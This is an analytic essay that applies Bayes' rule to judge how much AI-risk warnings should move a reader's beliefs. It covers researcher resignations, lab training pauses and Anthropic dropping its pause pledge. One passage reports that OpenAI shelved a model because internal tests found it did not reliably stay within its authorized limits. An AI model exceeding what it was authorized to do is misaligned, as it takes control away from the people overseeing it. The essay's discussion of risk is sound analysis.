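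Former employees don't all leave for the same reason. Alex Turner puts his p(doom) at 25%, but he resigned from Google DeepMind over a military contract that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so he shouldn't be counted among researchers who quit over extinction risk. According to Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Turner also thinks alignment research is going better than expected. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, he warned in a letter of "a whole series of interconnected crises", a threat that Gizmodo found vague and mostly undefined.

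### How far a warning should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to think about how much a warning is worth. Write D for "the danger is real" and W for "an insider gives a warning". Then

P(D|W) = P(W|D) × P(D) ÷ [P(W|D) × P(D) + P(W|not D) × P(not D)].

The important quantity is the ratio of P(W|D) to P(W|not D), which is how much likelier the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. A reader who initially puts the chance of danger at 5% can imagine 1,000 worlds that look the same to her, 50 of which are dangerous. All the ratios below are invented.

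- An insider might warn in half of the worlds, dangerous or not, because the warning is good for business. That leaves 25 dangerous worlds with a warning and 475 safe ones. The reader's probability is 25 ÷ 500, still 5%.
- A warning might come in 60% of the dangerous worlds and 40% of the safe ones, so that it is 1.5 times likelier if the danger is real. That gives 30 dangerous worlds and 380 safe ones, and her probability rises to about 7%.
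- An insider might make a large personal sacrifice in 8% of the dangerous worlds and 2% of the safe ones, which makes it four times likelier if the danger is real. That gives 4 dangerous worlds and 19 safe ones, and her probability rises to about 17%.

A sincere warning can still provide no evidence of danger. If a researcher would have believed the same argument in a world where AI was safe, her warning is equally likely in either world, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Insincere warnings are rare when giving one requires a personal sacrifice, but the sacrifice doesn't make sincere people more likely to be right.

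Repeated warnings are harder to weigh because they may not be independent. Fortune (2026) notes that people more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. If four such warnings were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, they would multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5, and raise the reader's estimate from 5% to 21%. If the last three repeated the first one's argument, the estimate should rise only to 7%. The people who gave the warnings had read many of the same papers, and some had worked in the same offices, so the right estimate is probably much nearer to 7%.

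Estimates of the ratio should also account for past warnings that proved wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that the company was months away from AI that improves itself out of control. If insiders often give warnings when the danger isn't near, P(W|not D) is high and the ratio is closer to 1. We can't tell from one anecdote how often this happens.

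### A resignation

Coxon's case looks like the third kind of warning, the costly act. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and he says he is leaving the industry. He told Axios that he no longer has anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might rise if people come to think AI is more powerful, or collapse if Congress bans what OpenAI is trying to build. He also became famous overnight, which some people would value highly.

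The sacrifice is decent evidence that he means what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right, because he doesn't claim to have found anything that other people don't know. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He fears that a company under pressure to race will cut corners later, and an outsider can judge that nearly as well as he can. He had spent four months at Anthropic and about three years at the two companies together, though the political scientist Ian Bremmer mocked him for reaching such a firm conclusion "after six weeks on the job". But he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he had a good view of how fast models improve and perhaps no better view than other researchers of whether people can control them.

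Another reason not to multiply the reader's odds by four is that nobody had picked Coxon out in advance. Suppose the two companies employ 5,000 people who might quit in protest, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any year if the danger isn't real and a 0.4% chance if it is. If the reader had asked beforehand whether Coxon would quit, his resignation would raise her estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 5% to 17%. But she learned only that somebody quit. The chance that at least one of 5,000 people does so in a year is 99.3% even if there is no danger, and practically 100% if there is, so the news raises her estimate only to 5.03%.

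The number of resignations would be far more informative, since at these made-up rates we would expect 5 in a safe world and 20 in a dangerous one. Fortune (2026) mentions that both companies had already seen high-profile departures over safety. Somebody would have to count them, leaving out people like Turner, and compare the count with how many employees leave other industries in protest. Until then, a reader who already knew that many AI researchers fear extinction has little reason to change her estimate because one more of them said so memorably. A reader who had assumed that nobody in the industry was worried, however, learned a great deal.

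### A shelved model

Companies can also take costly actions. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do.

Taken at face value, OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is better evidence than any resignation, because the company gave up income and had a specific finding about a specific model. But it may have had other reasons. After the summer's attacks, another incident could have ruined the company, so it may have shelved a model that it would have released a year earlier with the same test results. The government had delayed OpenAI's releases before, and the company may have preferred to act before officials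 did. Or the model may have been too expensive to run, or not enough of an improvement on the previous one, in which case citing safety made the company look better than the real reason would have.

The shelving also suggests both that the newest systems are harder to control than people hoped, which raises the risk, and that OpenAI will hold back a system it can't control, which lowers it. A reader might have thought that a new model had a 10% chance of being uncontrollable and that OpenAI would release such a model 50% of the time, which makes the chance of an uncontrollable release 5%. If the news changes her estimates to 20% and 25%, the chance is still 5%, so she has no reason to be more or less afraid.

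But her calculation only covers the public release. A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally. A halt to training can therefore be stronger evidence than a delayed release, because it reduces what exists inside the company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman describing the Hugging Face attack as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. OpenAI also halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls. A company might accept a two-week pause, about 4% of a year, for the sake of its reputation alone, so a short pause is weaker evidence than a long one would be.

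### A dropped promise

Anthropic used to promise in its safety policy that it would stop developing its models if it could not keep the risks under control. Prothom Alo reports that Anthropic dropped this promise in 2026, arguing that a company that paused alone would leave the industry to less cautious rivals and make everyone less safe.

This is very weak evidence of how dangerous the technology is, because a company with almost any view of the danger might do it. The company might have come to think the risks were smaller and the promise less useful. It might have seen dangerous systems coming and realized that the promise would soon be hard to keep. Or its lawyers might have disliked a public commitment that a court could one day interpret.

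Irving disputes Anthropic's reason. He thinks companies exaggerate the extent to which they face a pure coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. Reed quotes him as saying that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough to slow the race, but that the heads of the labs "only want to do the non-unilateral things". Anthropic's argument could still be right, depending on how much worse its rivals would be and how much its presence improves them. However, Anthropic is making that estimate itself, and it benefits from the answer.

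The dropped pledge is some evidence about whether a developer will stop in time, which is part of the risk. In the invented example about Amodei's 25%, the chance of disaster was 2% with careful development and 40% without it, and people had a 40% chance of being careful. If the news lowers that chance to 30%, the overall risk rises from about 25% to about 29%, although nobody has learned anything new about the machines. Amodei's November essay is slightly reassuring. He writes that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But the old pledge applied whenever Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, while this assurance applies only if Anthropic stops believing that anyone can build AI safely. Nobody outside the company could tell when that had happened.
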